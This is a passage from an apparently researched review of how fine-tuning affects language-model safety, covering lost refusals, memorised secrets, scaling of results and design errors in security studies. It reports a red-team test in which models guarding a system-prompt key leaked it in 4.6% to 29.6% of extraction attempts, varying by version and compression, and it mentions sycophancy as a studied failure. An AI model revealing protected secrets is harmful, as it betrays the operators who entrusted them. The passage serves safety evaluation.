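The study is less informative about refusals than about sycophancy. Providers' filters blocked some of the questions about dangerous requests, so some models have no result for the failure closest to lost refusals. Chen and colleagues planted no secrets, so their results do not show how well a model remembers a phone number from a realistic dataset.

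### Whether results carry over to larger models

The same study provides some of the broadest evidence on this question because it covers 17 models, from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers tried to use results from the weaker models to predict failures in the five strongest. They measured the accuracy of these predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

Three language models acting as forecasters had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.64 when they saw only the training data and a description of the model. When Chen and colleagues also gave them the results of weaker models fine-tuned on the same data, their AUCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. Experiments on small models therefore seem to help predict how larger ones behave. But knowing only how often each kind of failure occurs in general gave an AUC of 0.713, so much of the improvement may have come from learning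 which failures are common rather than what a particular dataset does to a larger model.

The dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in which combinations failed, the model for 19%, and the kind of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular pairings of model and dataset, and from noise. These are rough upper limits, but a remainder that large is a good reason not to assume that a dataset that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

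Experiments that varied only model size also gave conflicting results. Larger models lost more refusals in Abdel Sadek's recursive training, but they were steadier than the smallest model in Vishnubhotla's tests. The canary experiments mostly used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, so there is little direct evidence about how easily the largest commercial models memorise a secret planted in fine-tuning data.

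### Common errors of design

Researchers often overgeneralise from a few models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine common errors in every paper. In 34 papers, the researchers applied findings, at least in part, to models they had not tested. The review covers security research in general, including work on finding software bugs, so these rates may not hold for studies of fine-tuning.

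The most common error, which affected 62 papers at least in part, was failing to say exactly which model the study used. To test how much this can matter, Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in a model's system message, told the model to protect it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and a later version in 16.1%, but a paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could mean either version.

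Open models have a similar problem, because many people run compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. One copy of Llama 2 7B revealed the key in 11.2% of attempts before compression and 29.6% after compression to four bits per weight. In copies from another distributor, the rate fell from 6.1% to 4.0%. A safety test on the uncompressed model is therefore weak evidence about the compressed copy that a customer runs.

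Other errors described in the review also appear in research on fine-tuning. Up to 15 of the reviewed papers used labels from a language model without checking them. Such labels can distort a safety score, as Llama Guard's treatment of one-letter answers shows. Different measures of safety can also disagree even when each works as intended. Test data can overlap with training data, which may have happened when Li and colleagues trained models on AdvBench requests.

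### Reports from products in use

There is much less evidence from deployed products than from laboratories. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described a fine-tuned model that occasionally produced discriminatory or violent language. The developer had filtered every training prompt and was also filtering the model's output, which should have kept the abusive text from users. The account is unverified and includes no test of the original model. The developer suspected that the filter had missed abusive examples in the training data, so the model may have learned the language from them rather than lost its refusals through harmless training.

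The experiments include no confirmed case of a deployed fine-tuned model disclosing a secret from its training data. This gap in the public evidence is a poor guide to the risk. A customer who sees a phone number in an answer usually can't tell whether the model memorised it, copied it from a document or made it up. The company could check its training data, but it has little reason to publish what it finds. Provider records may not help either, since Microsoft keeps only the final decision on whether a model can go into use.

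### Whether laboratories exaggerate or understate the danger

Canary experiments probably exaggerate the risk to an ordinary customer record. Researchers often plant many copies of a secret, and frequently repeated canaries can make rarer ones easier to learn. Models may also memorize less of ordinary text than of famous novels. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of 100 programmers' notes from well-known software projects, and none of the models could complete any of them. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete notes, in case alignment had been suppressing memorized text, and it still reproduced none. The models may never have seen these notes in pretraining, in which case fine-tuning could not have recovered them.

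Some refusal experiments also use unusually harsh conditions. Few companies would knowingly make 5% of their training data openly harmful, train on it for 20 epochs, or select the harmless examples most likely to damage safety. A commercial product may have filters that stop a harmful answer after the model has written it.

Most safety tests consist of a few hundred or a few thousand requests, often in English and without any follow-up questions. Tests this small can miss leaks that only a few prompts trigger. Suppose that one in 100,000 relevant questions makes a model reveal a customer's phone number. A test with 1,000 such questions has about a 1% chance of finding the leak, but a public product that receives a million of them would reveal the number about ten times.

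How far the results on secrets apply depends heavily on the product. Experiments that plant many copies of a secret probably overstate the risk to a record that appears once in a large training set, especially if only a few employees can use the model. They could understate the risk for a small company that trains for many epochs on a short file and then opens the model to the public. Tests of refusals on open models are a fair guide to products built from the same models with similar settings, unless the company adds its own filters.
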